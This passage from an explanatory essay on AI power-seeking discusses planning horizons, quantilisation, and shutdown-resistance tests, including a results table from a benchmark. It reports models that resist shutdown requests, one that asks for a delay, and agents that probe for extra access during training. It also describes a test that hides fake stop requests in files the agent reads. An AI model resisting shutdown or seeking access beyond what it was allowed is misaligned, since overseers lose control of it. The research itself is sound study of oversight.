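But an agent that looks only two days ahead will neglect any work that brings benefits later. It would skip maintenance and gradual improvements to its own code, and it has no reason to leave its work in good order for whoever takes over. People could do the long-term planning and give it one short task after another. If the company instead trains a chain of short-lived agents on how the whole project turns out after 100 days, the chain may come to behave like a single agent that plans 100 days ahead.

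Developers can also limit how hard an AI searches for the best plan. If it accepts any plan that achieves its goal well enough, it might still accept a terrible one, such as seizing the country's computers. A safer method, known as quantilisation, starts with the plans people would ordinarily try and chooses at random among, say, the best 1%. This makes any given plan at most 100 times as likely as it is when people choose. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, the risk is then at most one in 10,000 per decision.

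The drawback is that the AI never finds a plan much better than the best things people already do. The small risks also add up. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. This method therefore suits occasional advice better than running a factory.

Many customers will want an AI to run the factory. A business owner wants next year's profits as well as this week's, and breaking tasks into two-day pieces takes up her time. If her competitor's AI can plan a year ahead, she has a reason to buy one that can too, even if she would feel safer with one that can't.

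### Do current models stop when told to?

Clear instructions can make models much less likely to resist shutdown. Thorstad reports that in Palisade's shutdown test, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept working in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody told them to allow the shutdown. An instruction to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models they tested also stopped resisting when told that a more capable system would replace them, although this should have given a model that valued its own survival more reason to resist.

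*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest test so far. The team, which includes Thornley, took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what each model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The team ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models, based on fixing software bugs (SWE-bench), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and real developers' sessions.

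Biyani and colleagues also ran the first two kinds of task without the signature system. In another test, they hid fake requests in the files and query results the agent was reading. The right response was to carry on working.

| Model | Didn't stop, SWE-bench | Didn't stop, Terminal-Bench | Didn't stop, Terminal-Bench without signatures | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
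| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Most of these models nearly always stop when they can check who is asking. But good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another, as Qwen's rates of 0.9% and 11.7% show. Without signatures there is a trade-off, because a model that obeys every request to stop is easy for a stranger to sabotage. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also obeyed most of the fake ones.

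Not all of the failures seem to fit the instrumental argument. On Terminal-Bench, the model described the request as suspicious in 39% of the responses that failed to stop, and most of those came from Qwen. The argument better fits the 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the setting, in which the model put the task ahead of the request. Kimi once confirmed that a request was genuine and then asked for a delay because its finished work was "unsubmitted". In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature.

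The test measures whether a model stops, not whether it would sabotage a switch. It also doesn't compare the same model before and after safety training, so it can't show how much of the good behaviour comes from training. Fable 5 went from 23% to 0% on Terminal-Bench with the signature system added and no retraining.

Thorstad expects training to carry over to new situations better than Krakovna and Kramar assume. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. The results partly support him, since models mostly do stop when asked in settings chosen by outsiders. But a request to stop a coding task is fairly familiar, and none of these tests gave a model much to gain by refusing.

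The evidence on resource-seeking is less encouraging, since OpenAI's agents increasingly probed for extra access as training went on. Penalties would work only when developers noticed the probing, which is harder to spot than a failure to stop.

### An obedient machine can still take the job

If all this work succeeded, people would have much less reason to fear losing what they own to a power-seeking AI. But their wages would be no safer, because an AI that doesn't resist being shut down can still do their jobs for less money.

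The safety tax would help workers only slightly. If safer training made machines 10% slower, the ceiling on wages would rise by 10%, say from $3 an hour to $3.30. Safer machines might also spread faster, because some hospitals and banks might use an AI only if they could stop it.
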